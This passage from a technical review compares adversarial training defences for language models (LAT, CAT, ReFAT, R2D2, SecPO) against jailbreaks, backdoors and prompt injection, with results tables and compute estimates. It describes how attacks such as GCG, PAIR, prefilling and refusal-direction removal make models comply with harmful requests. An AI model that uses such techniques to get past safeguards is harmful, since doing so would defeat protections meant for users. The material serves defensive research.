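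The experiments on text generation, which didn't test jailbreaks, had mixed results. Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text that included eight trojans, then trained it further on desirable text only. LAT was at least as good as the embedding attack at making the model forget the undesirable text. LAT was better at removing trojans on one dataset, and the embedding attack was better on the other. Every method they tried made a trojan stronger under some settings.

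### Aiming the attack at a harmful reply

An untargeted attack is a poor match for jailbreaks. When the correct output is a refusal, the attack succeeds by making the refusal unlikely, whether the model then complies or produces nonsense. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a targeted attack, which searches for perturbations that make a specific harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely. The model then trains, with the perturbations still in place, to make the refusal likely and the harmful reply unlikely.

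Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, which usually worked better than perturbing one. In the jailbreak experiments, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. The attack changed hidden states only at the prompt's positions, because the attacker and the model train on different replies to the prompt. They combined this attack with the embedding attack from CAT and with ordinary refusal training. For Llama 3 8B, they also penalised changes in the model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

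The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. The rates for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both continuous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
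| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement against GCG, but it made PAIR more successful. Adding the continuous attacks lowered the success rate of every remaining attack. It also lowered the MMLU score from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues put the compute, counted in forward and backward passes, at 9 times that of refusal training, compared with 6,558 times that of refusal training for R2D2. Each run took less than 12 hours on a single GPU.

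These figures don't show how much of the gain comes from attacking hidden states, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't train a version of Llama 3 against the embedding attack alone. They did train such a version of Llama 2 7B Chat, and adding the hidden-state attack gave the best average robustness. They also trained Llama 3 with an untargeted attack, which did less damage to general performance and protected about as well against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

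The clearest evidence for attacking hidden states comes from Sheshadri and colleagues' work on backdoors, also called trojans. They took five models with known backdoors and trained them to prefer harmless replies, without using the triggers. A separate reward model then scored the models' replies to prompts containing the trigger, giving safer replies higher scores. For one backdoor, the score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 when the training included LAT. They report that LAT greatly improved backdoor removal in all five models. A search over text would have had to find each trigger or something close to it, whereas the hidden-state attack needed only an example of the harmful behaviour.

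LAT may also change more of the model's internal workings than ordinary fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge, then retrained them on two examples of it, repeated up to 20 times. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 59.9% in models trained with it. The knowledge evidently remained in both cases, but was somewhat harder to recover after LAT. They say their results support but don't confirm the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour, and they didn't examine that circuitry directly.

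### ReFAT: removing one direction instead of searching

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) presents ReFAT, which has no gradient search in its inner loop. It uses the refusal feature, a direction that separates a model's activations on harmful instructions from those on harmless ones. If r is a vector of length one in that direction and h is an activation, removing the feature gives

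h − (h · r) r

where h · r measures how far h extends along r. Removing this component tends to stop a model from refusing, so it serves as a ready-made attack. ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful instructions even when the feature is missing.

The direction changes as the model learns, so ReFAT recalculates it every four updates from 32 sampled harmful and harmless instructions. This takes forward passes on a small sample, whereas CAT and LAT need several forward and backward passes for every attacked example. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* compares ReFAT with R2D2, CAT and LAT. It also includes the same refusal training without feature removal, which is the right control for testing whether the removal itself helps.

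The drawback of ReFAT is that, at any point in training, it applies the same change to every prompt instead of searching for the worst case. It therefore prepares the model only for attacks that work by suppressing this one direction. If an attack works in some other way, a gradient search might find a similar perturbation, but ReFAT would not.

### A frozen model and a pruned copy

He and colleagues kept the gradient search and tried to reduce the compute on both sides of LAT, the weight update and the attack. They worked with classifiers, mainly for film reviews and spam, so an attack succeeds when it changes the predicted label. Their method, LAT-ReFT, freezes the model's weights and trains a small edit to the hidden states at one layer:

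h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R picks out 64 directions in the hidden state h. The edit replaces the values along those directions with new ones computed from h using the trained matrix W and vector b, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The trained parameters amount to 0.0066% of Llama 3.1 8B.

The edit has to cover enough tokens and enough directions. When He and colleagues edited only the last token of the input, GCG succeeded 61% of the time on Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, because attention had carried the effects of the attack over from earlier tokens. Editing the last 20 tokens lowered the rate to 26%. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded 94% of the time with 4 directions, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64. These results suggest that robustness needs more capacity than ordinary fine-tuning, for which low-rank changes are often enough.

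He and colleagues reduce the compute of the attack by running the search on a smaller copy of the model. They make the copy by removing the lowest-scoring 25% of neurons from the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Each neuron's score is based on its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, so neurons that are both active and influential rank highest. They then run eight PGD steps on the pruned copy and apply the resulting perturbation to the full model.

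Computing perturbations on a pruned copy of the model works only within narrow limits. With Pythia on film reviews, pruning 25% of the neurons cut the compute per training step by about 20% but raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Pruning 50% raised it to 89%, close to the 97% for an undefended model. The choice of neurons matters just as much as the number. When a random 25% were removed, the success rate was 95%. Perturbations that work on a badly pruned copy evidently have little effect on the full model, so it learns little from them.

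In the wider comparison by He and colleagues, training against continuous attacks worked better than R2D2 on film reviews. GCG attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 2% of the time after full LAT, 8% after CAT, 15% after LAT-ReFT and 58% after a version of R2D2. The test was fairly weak, with 10 GCG steps instead of the usual 500, and R2D2 might have improved with more training. R2D2 did far better than LAT on a password-matching task with very short inputs.

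On average across the three models, LAT-ReFT with the pruned copy used 29.6% less compute per step than LAT with full fine-tuning. The saving was 41% on Qwen 2.5 3B and 32% on Pythia, but only 16% on Llama, the largest of the three. Part of the saving on Qwen comes from placing the attack at layer 18 instead of layer 8, where the LAT baseline placed it, so gradients were backpropagated through fewer layers. Peak GPU memory fell much further, by 57% on Pythia and 74% on Qwen, which could matter more than the compute saving to a research group with only one GPU.

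## How large the cost multiplier is

According to published figures, GCG-based training takes from about 4 to about 700 times as much compute as continuous training. Xhonneux and colleagues report a multiplier of 299, but other numbers in the same table imply multipliers of 128.5, 490 and 708. The estimates of He and colleagues imply about 20 for one model and 4 to 5 for two smaller ones. Much of the spread arises because some figures are for a single attack, while others are for a weight update or a whole training run.

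### The figure of 299

Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 forward and backward passes per attacked example for the search in R2D2 and 20 each for the search in CAT and CAPO, a ratio of 128.5.

This ratio already accounts for the passes R2D2 saves by reusing old attacks from its pool. A default GCG attack of 500 steps takes 257,000 passes, 12,850 times as many as the PGD attack.

For a whole run, the count is

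passes = updates × [2 × ordinary examples + attacked examples × (search passes + 4)]

where both kinds of example are per update. An ordinary example needs one forward and one backward pass. An attacked example needs four passes after the search, because the toward and away losses each take a forward and a backward pass.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search passes per attacked example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
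| Attacked examples per update | 32 of 256 | 8 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Attacked examples in the run | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Passes in the run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In the same table, R2D2 takes 299 times as many passes as CAPO and 708 times as many as CAT. The ratio is higher for CAT because seven-eighths of each CAT batch is ordinary conversation that needs no search. Xhonneux and colleagues slightly undercount CAT's passes. They count 54 ordinary conversations per batch, but a batch of 64 with 8 attacked requests leaves 56. Correcting this raises CAT's total to 237,120 passes and lowers the ratio to about 698.

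Both whole-run ratios partly reflect how many examples each method attacked. Including the losses, R2D2 takes 2,574 passes per attacked example and CAPO takes 24, a ratio of 107. R2D2 also attacked 2.8 times as many examples, which brings the whole-run ratio to about 299. The number of examples attacked depends on the length of the run, which the researchers chose. They trained Llama 2 with CAT for two epochs instead of five, which by the same count would raise the ratio for CAT from about 700 to about 1,750.

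Counting passes also treats every pass as equal, although a backward pass to all the weights takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. This hardly matters here, because candidate passes make up nearly all of R2D2's total. Converting the passes to NT changes the ratio for CAPO from 299 to 301.

Sequence length could matter more. Xhonneux and colleagues cut off training sequences at 256 tokens for CAT and 128 for CAPO. If R2D2's sequences were twice as long as CAPO's, the ratio in operations would be about 600. They also don't count passes through CAPO's reference model, which would add about 8% to CAPO's total. A program can avoid repeating these passes by storing the outputs, because the reference model always receives the same unattacked prompts.

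### How long the R2D2 run was

R2D2's developers describe a run of 500 updates with 8 attacked examples each, or 4,000 attacks in total. In this comparison, Xhonneux and colleagues assume a much longer run of 2,000 updates with 32 attacked examples each, or 64,000 attacks. They cite R2D2's code repository for the batch size.

Reducing R2D2 to 500 updates, with nothing else changed, lowers its number of passes to 75 times CAPO's and about 175 times CAT's. If it also attacks 8 examples per update, R2D2 takes about 10.3 million passes, which is 19 times as many as CAPO and 44 times as many as CAT.

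The reported training time also suggests a shorter run. At 1,567.8 seconds per update, 2,000 updates would take 871 GPU-hours, but R2D2's developers report 128. Even 500 updates would take 218 GPU-hours at that speed, so the two groups' figures don't match exactly, possibly because they ran the code at different speeds. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) left the description empty on the download page for the trained model, *zephyr_7b_r2d2*, so the page doesn't explain the difference.

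Continuous training takes far less compute than R2D2 by any of these counts. The figure of 299 is the least certain part of the claim because it depends on a run with 16 times as many attacks as R2D2's developers describe.

### The figure of 490

Using Mistral 7B on one A100, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,567.8 seconds per update for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for CAT, a ratio of 490. However, the R2D2 update covers 256 examples and the CAT update only 64. Per example, the times are about 6.1 and 0.05 seconds, a ratio of 122. This comparison is fair because both methods attack one example in eight, and the ratio is close to the 107 obtained by counting passes.

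The time for CAPO is harder to explain. Xhonneux and colleagues report 3.2 seconds per update for both CAPO and CAT, although a CAPO update needs 1,536 passes and a CAT update about 300. CAPO's shorter sequences could account for a factor of about two, but not for the full fivefold difference in passes.

Running times like these depend heavily on how well a program uses the GPU. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore compare attacks by number of floating-point operations in *Risk Under Pressure*. They argue that the choice of GPU, software and batching can change an attack's running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack any harder.

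### Formulas for CAT and LAT

He and colleagues also count operations, and they give a formula for each method. For CAT with k PGD steps, it is approximately

CAT = 4kNT + 8NT = (4k + 8)NT

The first term is the compute for the search. The second is the compute for two losses, one on the original example and one on the attacked example. Each loss requires a forward pass and a backward pass through the frozen model to the LoRA adapters. Computing the gradients of the adapter weights adds less than 0.02NT.

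With ten PGD steps, a CAT training step takes 48NT of compute, which is 8 times an ordinary full training step (6NT) and 12 times an ordinary LoRA step (4NT). The simpler formula in the opening section gave 11 for LoRA because it left out the loss on the original example.

The formula for LAT has to allow for the layer at which the attack takes place:

LAT = 2(k + 3)NT + 2kρNT + 8NT

Here ρ is the share of the layers above the attacked one, which are the only layers a search gradient has to pass through. The first term covers the k forward passes of the search and three others, including one used only to record the shape of the hidden states. The last term is larger than it would be with adapters, because He and colleagues update all the weights in LAT.

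The attack on Llama 3.1 8B targets layer 4 of 32, so ρ is 27/32, or about 0.84. With eight PGD steps, the terms are 22NT, 13.5NT and 8NT, which add up to 43.5NT.

The table gives their estimates in trillions of operations per 512-token training example, with the multiple of an ordinary full step in brackets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full step | 23.0 (1) | 9.5 (1) | 4.0 (1) |
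| CAT, ten PGD steps | 184.5 (8.0) | 75.9 (8.0) | 32.2 (8.0) |
| LAT, eight PGD steps | 167.0 (7.2) | 66.4 (7.0) | 28.6 (7.1) |
| LAT-ReFT with a pruned copy | 139.8 (6.1) | 39.2 (4.1) | 19.6 (4.9) |
| R2D2, adapted to classifiers | 3,750.4 (163) | 331.2 (35) | 161.7 (40) |

The two formulas reproduce the CAT and LAT figures for all three models almost exactly. LAT is lower than CAT only because it uses fewer PGD steps. With eight steps, CAT would take 40NT, slightly less than LAT on any of the three models.

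CAT was slower than LAT in measured time, the reverse of their order by estimated operations. With eight attack steps per training step, a CAT training step took 0.79 seconds on Pythia and a LAT training step took 0.65. On Qwen, the times were 0.86 and 0.65 seconds. He and colleagues timed each method's main training computation as its own code defines it, so the measurements may not cover the same work. Even so, an estimate in operations can't reliably rank two methods whose totals are this close.

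The LAT-ReFT figure for Llama seems too high. It matches He and colleagues' formula only if the copy of the model used for the search keeps all its neurons. They describe removing a quarter of the MLP neurons, which should bring the figure down to about 121 trillion operations. The saving over LAT would then be about 28% instead of 16%, much closer to the savings on the other two models.

### Why He and colleagues' ratio is lower

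In the table above, the GCG-based method takes 20 times as much compute as CAT on Llama, 4.4 times on Qwen and 5.0 times on Pythia. The GCG-based method is a version of R2D2 that He and colleagues took from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). In each round of training, it attacks 200 examples with GCG, adds the results to a pool, and then trains the model for 200 updates on a mixture of stored attacks and unaltered examples.

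Each GCG step tests 128 candidates instead of 512, which reduces the compute per step from 1,028NT to 260NT. But each attack runs for more steps than in the original R2D2, starting at 11 in the first round and rising by 3 per round. The five rounds on Llama average 17 steps, so an attack takes 4,420NT on average, not much less than the original method's 5,140NT.

Using each attack more than once reduces compute the most. On Llama, the program generates 1,000 attacks and processes 4,000 training examples, so the search takes 1,105NT per training example. Adding 6NT for the weight update gives 1,111NT, or 23 times CAT's 48NT. The original R2D2 searches again each time it trains on an attack, and by the same count it uses 107 times as much compute as CAT per attacked example. Training on four examples per attack explains most of the difference between 107 and 20.

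The same count doesn't reproduce the figures for the smaller models. The last two columns are in trillions of operations per training example.

| Model | Rounds | Average GCG steps per attack | Training examples per attack | Estimate from the settings | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 17 | 4 | 4,270 | 3,750.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7 | 20 | 8 | 1,040 | 331.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 4 | 15.5 | 8 | 340 | 161.7 |

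The estimate is 14% above the reported figure for Llama, but about twice the reported figure for Pythia and three times that for Qwen. It assumes that every pass covers 512 tokens, though many of the film reviews are shorter. Correcting for this would lower all three estimates by a similar proportion, so it can't explain why the gap is so much larger for Pythia and Qwen than for Llama. Stopping each attack as soon as it succeeds could reduce compute by a different amount for each model, but He and colleagues don't describe such a rule for GCG.

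How they count the gradient can't explain the gap either. Ehghaghi and colleagues, who also use 128 candidates, assume that the backward pass takes much more compute, to account for GCG's extra computation over the vocabulary. But this raises the total only from 260NT to 262NT per step.

If the stated settings are right, the GCG-based method should take about 23 times as much compute as CAT on Llama, 14 times as much on Qwen and 11 times as much on Pythia. The ratio is highest on Llama mainly because He and colleagues used batches of 4 on it instead of the 8 they used on the other models, which halved the number of training examples per attack. They chose the smaller batches because larger updates had hurt Llama's accuracy on unaltered text. With batches of 8, the ratio on Llama would be about 12. Model size has little effect on the ratio, since N is a factor in both methods' compute and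 cancels out, so these figures aren't evidence that GCG needs more compute relative to CAT as models grow.

### What else changes the figures

The search settings have a large and predictable effect on the compute ratio between R2D2 and CAT. If R2D2 tested 128 candidates per step instead of 512, it would take about 27 times as much compute per attacked example as CAT, down from 107. If R2D2 kept 512 candidates but CAT used one PGD step instead of ten, CAT's compute would fall to 12NT and the ratio would rise to about 430. Neither calculation accounts for how these changes would affect the trained model's robustness.

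The share of attacked examples affects the multiplier even more. An attacked example in CAT takes 8 times as much compute as an ordinary full step, but CAT attacks only one example in eight. The other seven take 4NT each because CAT trains adapters. The average is therefore 9.5NT, which is 1.6 times an ordinary full step and 2.4 times an ordinary LoRA step. The same averaging lowers R2D2's multiplier from 859 to 108. Relative to a full step, CAT's multiplier is thus 8 if a researcher counts only the attacked examples and 1.6 if they count the whole batch.

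These averages are for examples of equal length, but harmful requests are often much shorter than ordinary conversations. For a 100-token request, R2D2's search and losses take 859 times as much compute as an ordinary step on 100 tokens, but only 168 times as much as an ordinary step on a 512-token conversation. CAT's multiplier falls in the same proportion, from 8 to 1.6, so the ratio between the two methods stays the same as long as both use requests of the same length. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, a harmful request with its GCG suffix averaged 80 to 120 tokens, far fewer than the 512 that He and colleagues assume.

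Caching could greatly reduce the compute needed for long inputs. He and colleagues add a 10-token suffix to the end of a film review, and their formula counts a pass over the whole text for every candidate. With caching, each candidate pass would process only the 10 suffix tokens. A GCG step on a 512-token input would then take about 9NT instead of 260NT, even with full-length passes for the gradient. On Llama, the total would fall from 1,111NT to about 44NT per training example, slightly less than CAT.

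That estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the compute for the suffix's attention to the stored text, and because GPUs usually run many short passes less efficiently than a few long ones. Caching helps GCG much less on short harmful requests, which leave little shared text to store. CAT can't use caching because it perturbs every token's embedding, but LAT could, since He and colleagues perturb only the last 20 tokens.

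The baseline also varies between papers. Sheshadri and colleagues use ordinary refusal training as the baseline for their multiples of 9 for LAT and 6,558 for R2D2, which implies that R2D2 takes about 729 times as much compute as LAT. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compares an attacker's compute with that of the model's entire pretraining. On a 100-token prompt, the default GCG attack takes 86,000 times the compute of a training step, but only about 0.003% of the compute needed to pretrain the model on 300 billion tokens.

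### The methods on one scale

The table below compares each method with an ordinary full training step of 6NT on the same number of tokens. None of the figures includes caching. The rows for LAT and the classifier version of R2D2 use figures reported by He and colleagues, and the other rows are calculated from the formulas.

| Method | Compute per training example | Multiple of an ordinary full step |
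|---|---|---|
| CAT, ten PGD steps, one example in eight attacked | 9.5NT | 1.6 |
| CAT, one PGD step, every example attacked | 12NT | 2 |
| LAT, eight PGD steps | 42NT to 43.5NT | 7.0 to 7.2 |
| CAT, ten PGD steps, every example attacked | 48NT | 8 |
| R2D2, adapted to classifiers | 209NT to 977NT | 35 to 163 |
| R2D2, one example in eight attacked | 649NT | 108 |
| R2D2, every example attacked | 5,152NT | 859 |
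| GCG from scratch, 500 steps | 514,000NT | 86,000 |

To make its multiplier comparable with these, a paper has to specify the ordinary step used as the baseline, including which weights that step updates and how many tokens it processes. It also has to give the number of search steps and candidates per attack, the share of training examples attacked, and how often each attack is used for training. If the program caches shared text, the paper should give the number of tokens actually processed in each candidate pass. A ratio between whole runs also requires the number of updates in each, and a ratio between running times requires the batch sizes and the hardware.

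## Whether robustness to continuous perturbations carries over to text

Training on continuous attacks avoids the compute of a text search, but this helps only if the trained model also resists text attacks. It may not, because replacing a token changes the embedding far more than CAT does in training. For the 7-billion-parameter models, CAT can move each token's embedding by up to 5% or 7.5% of the average embedding length. If two embeddings are of average length and roughly perpendicular, the distance between them is about 1.41 times that length, or 19 to 28 times CAT's limit. GCG's prompts therefore lie far outside the region that CAT trains on, and any protection against them depends on the model generalising.

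Xhonneux and colleagues found that robustness to continuous perturbations does carry over to text, at least for GCG attacks, which succeeded less often against all five models after CAT. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, but this apparently rests on only four versions of Gemma, all trained with CAPO. The correlation suggests that, within one model family and training method, settings that protect better against continuous attacks also protect better against GCG. It doesn't show whether the same relationship holds for other model families or training methods.

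Broken models could also inflate such a correlation, because a model that can't answer any question resists every attack, whether in text or in embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the settings so widely that some Gemma models became very robust but useless, with an MMLU score of zero.

### Film reviews, spam and passwords

He and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training the same classifiers against both kinds of attack and testing them all with the same short GCG search. The table gives the share of 100 test examples on which GCG turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They didn't report CAT results for spam or passwords.

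| Model and task | No defence | R2D2 variant | CAT | LAT | LAT-ReFT with pruned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, film reviews | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia 1.4B, film reviews | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| Pythia 1.4B, spam | 96% | 11% | – | 29% | 8% |
| Pythia 1.4B, passwords | 92% | 4% | – | 88% | 52% |

LAT did best on film reviews with all three models, but the gap of 2% to 58% on Llama is unusually large. On Pythia, LAT beat R2D2 by only five reviews out of 100, and CAT tied with R2D2 on both smaller models. R2D2 may have done badly on Llama because its training there was weaker. Besides halving the batch size, He and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the value they used for the other models. They also chose LAT's layer and perturbation size for film reviews from a sweep of settings,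 but describe no such sweep for R2D2. However, R2D2 seems to have trained on attacked versions of the same 100 examples that they used for testing, which should have helped it on every task.

LAT barely helped on passwords. GCG succeeded 88% of the time against the LAT model, compared with 92% for the undefended model and 4% for the model trained on GCG. Up to 500 tries with random tokens fooled the LAT model on 51% of the examples and never fooled the R2D2 model, so GCG's success against LAT wasn't due to unusually clever suffixes.

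He and colleagues attribute the failure to the length of the attack suffix relative to the input. The password inputs have 12 to 20 tokens and the attack adds a 10-token suffix, which makes up between a third and almost half of the resulting text. In a film review of 100 to 500 tokens, the same suffix makes up 2% to 9%. They suggest that training on hidden-state perturbations transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt.

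That may be right, but a result from one model on one task isn't enough to establish it. The tasks differ in more than length. The sentiment of a film review is spread over many words, so a classifier can ignore a few strange ones, whereas matching passwords depends on exact tokens. LAT also did worse than R2D2 on spam, where the emails have the same range of lengths as the film reviews. A cleaner test would keep the task fixed and vary only the length of the suffix.

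### What the theory assumes

There is some theoretical support for continuous training. He and colleagues cite *Understanding and Improving Continuous LLM Adversarial Training via In-Context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) as a justification for it, and they prove a result of their own about LAT-ReFT, the version of LAT that freezes the model and trains a small edit to its hidden states. Their result concerns text attacks that affect only the last L tokens, all of which the edit covers. It limits how much such an attack can change what the final token receives from attention in the next layer:

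change in attention output ≤ e · [ B_V + M · a · (B_Q + L · B_K) ]

Here e is the error remaining after the edit, measured as the largest distance between an edited hidden state and the state the model would have had without the attack. B_V, B_Q and B_K are upper limits on the size of the attention layer's value, query and key matrices, and M is an upper limit on the size of its value vectors. The constant a measures how quickly the attention weights change in response to small changes in the queries and keys. If e is small, the attack has little effect. The overall bound becomes looser as the window length L grows, because the attack can shift the attention weights from more positions.

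The theorem assumes that e is small, which may not hold for real text. The edit is trained to undo perturbations found by gradient search, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it also undoes the larger changes that real tokens cause. In the password experiment, the edit covered 20 tokens and the suffix had only 10, so the attack met the theorem's condition on position. GCG still succeeded 52% of the time, so the edit evidently didn't restore the hidden states closely enough.

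The theorem also compares each attacked state with an unattacked state at the same position. A suffix adds positions that the original input didn't have, so it isn't obvious which states the edit should restore there.

### Continuous attacks against prompt injection

The most recent negative result is on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore such instructions. They tried using continuous attacks instead of a text search during training, but abandoned them.

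Chen and colleagues' continuous attack adds ten new embeddings to the injected text, whereas CAT slightly changes the existing ones. The new embeddings start as those of common words such as "the" and "and", and an optimiser then adjusts them for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey the injection. They tried both numbers of steps with the new embeddings scattered through the injection, between two sentences, and at the end, which made six configurations.

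The model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. The baseline recipe, Meta-SecAlign, used the same loss with fixed injection templates and no search. The test applied six fixed templates to each of 9,160 examples and counted an attack as successful if any of the six worked.

| Placement of the added embeddings | Attack success, 5 steps | Attack success, 10 steps | MMLU-Pro, 5 steps | MMLU-Pro, 10 steps |
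|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 7.0% | 4.4% | 45.3% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% | 45.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 4.4% | 2.2% | 46.7% | 38.9% |

The baseline had an attack success rate of 1.8%, lower than any continuous version. It scored 46.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Only one continuous version matched that score, and none exceeded it. More search steps made the continuous versions safer but less capable. When the embeddings were placed between sentences, going from five steps to ten lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 83.0% to 69.7%.

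These figures are poor evidence about stronger attacks, because the test used only fixed templates. Attacks that adapt to the model succeeded against the baseline 85% to 95% of the time, although the templates succeeded only 1.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on optimised text attacks, and it resisted adaptive attacks far better than the baseline. Its success rate on the templates was 2.3%, also worse than the baseline's. A continuous version with a rate of 2.2% might therefore have resisted adaptive attacks too, but Chen and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on the continuous versions.

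The experiment also leaves out CAT's ordinary conversations. The reference model in its DPO loss reads the injected text, whereas CAPO's reads the unattacked prompt. The loss of general ability is a reason for caution when adding continuous attacks to an existing training recipe, but it doesn't show that CAT or CAPO would fail against prompt injection.

### SecPO's training on text attacks

For their main method, Chen and colleagues ran PAIR inside the training loop. For each training example, an attacker model proposed eight injections per round, the model in training responded to each, and a judge model scored the responses from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the program trained the model on the highest-scoring injection. Commercial models wrote and judged the attacks, so the program could run many searches in parallel.

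The PAIR search uses much less compute than GCG. If each attempt processes about as many tokens as the training example, the 240 attempts per example take about 480NT, which is 80 times the compute of an ordinary full training step, compared with about 857 times for the GCG search in R2D2. The PAIR figure leaves out the attacker and judge models and would rise with longer responses. Over the whole run of 19,157 examples, the search made about 4.6 million attempts, and training took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours.

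Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. DPO discourages the trained model from moving too far from the original model. On an injected prompt, however, the original model tends to obey the injection, so staying close to it works against the purpose of the training. The SecPO loss instead compares the trained model's behaviour on the injected prompt with the original model's behaviour on the clean one:

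loss = −log σ( β · log [ f(y | x′) / f₀(y | x) ] − β · log [ f(ŷ | x′) / f₀(ŷ | x) ] )

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the prompt with the injection, y is the reply to the user's request, and ŷ is the reply to the injected request. The trained model is f, the original model is f₀, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. DPO uses x′ in all four places. CAPO had already used the clean prompt for its reference model in 2024.

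The next table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The three adaptive attacks were not used in training. Two of them, a genetic search and TAP, get up to 800 attempts each. The third, PISmith, trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning and gets 10 attempts.

| Training | Fixed templates | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
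| DPO on fixed templates | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| DPO on PAIR attacks | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| SecPO on PAIR attacks | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on stronger text attacks, and the new loss cuts the remaining success rates by more than half. Average performance on six tests of ordinary ability changed by no more than a percentage point. Training on PAIR attacks also protected against GCG, whose suffixes look nothing like PAIR's fluent prompts. With the SecPO loss, GCG succeeded 15.4% of the time after training on fixed templates and 5.8% after training on PAIR attacks. R2D2's training on GCG had given little protection against PAIR.

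Developers can also reuse text attacks on other models, an advantage that compute per step doesn't capture. Chen and colleagues saved the injections found against Llama and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large, in 7 hours on 8 GPUs with no new search. After this training, the genetic search succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed templates. In AgentDojo, a test in which the model carries out tasks with tools, the rate fell from 78.8% to 8.8%, although this test had only 80 cases. A continuous perturbation can't be reused this way because its numbers have meaning only in the embedding space of the model that produced it.

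Training on text doesn't always work this well. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier method, ARLAS, trained models on attacks generated with reinforcement learning, and its reported gain was only about 1%, even against fixed attacks.

### Combining the two kinds of attack

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines continuous and text attacks in a single training method. This is appealing because continuous attacks could supply most of the training signal with little compute, while a few text attacks could cover the kinds of prompt that small perturbations miss.

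The compute a mixture takes depends mainly on where the text attacks come from. A CAT training step on an attacked example takes 48NT, and an R2D2 step takes 5,152NT. If a developer used R2D2's search for just 1% of the attacked examples and CAT for the rest, the average would be about 99NT, twice as much as CAT alone. At 10%, it would be about 558NT, nearly 12 times as much. Stored text attacks, like those used to train Qwen3.6-27B, would add almost no compute, but they wouldn't adapt to the model as it changes.

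### When continuous training is a good substitute

The length of the added text doesn't by itself explain when protection carries over. GCG's usual suffix has 20 tokens, about as many as a one-sentence harmful request, but CAT greatly reduced GCG's success on such requests. Xhonneux and colleagues also tested an attack that puts 64 examples of compliance before the request, adding far more text than the request contains. It succeeded 42% to 100% of the time against four of the original models and never against the same models after CAT. They judged these replies by hand because some were too garbled for the automatic classifier.

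Whether the attack changes the original request may matter more. A GCG suffix or a series of examples leaves the harmful request in the prompt, so a model that has learned to recognise such requests can refuse them regardless of the surrounding text. PAIR rewrites the request, which may be why CAT protected so little against it on Mistral and Phi-3-Mini. On the password task, the added tokens can interfere with the comparison the classifier has to make, and the classifier has no simple rule like refusal that it can use instead. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

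Refusals can also make robustness seem to carry over to text better than it does. After CAT, Phi-3-Mini answered only 65% of harmless requests written as commands, down from 97.5%, so it had partly learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and R2D2 sometimes refused a command but answered a polite version of the same request. When they reworded the harmful test requests politely, CAT still lowered the attack success rate, from 52.5% to zero on Zephyr and from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral. The classifier had marked several harmful answers as safe, so the true rates may be higher.

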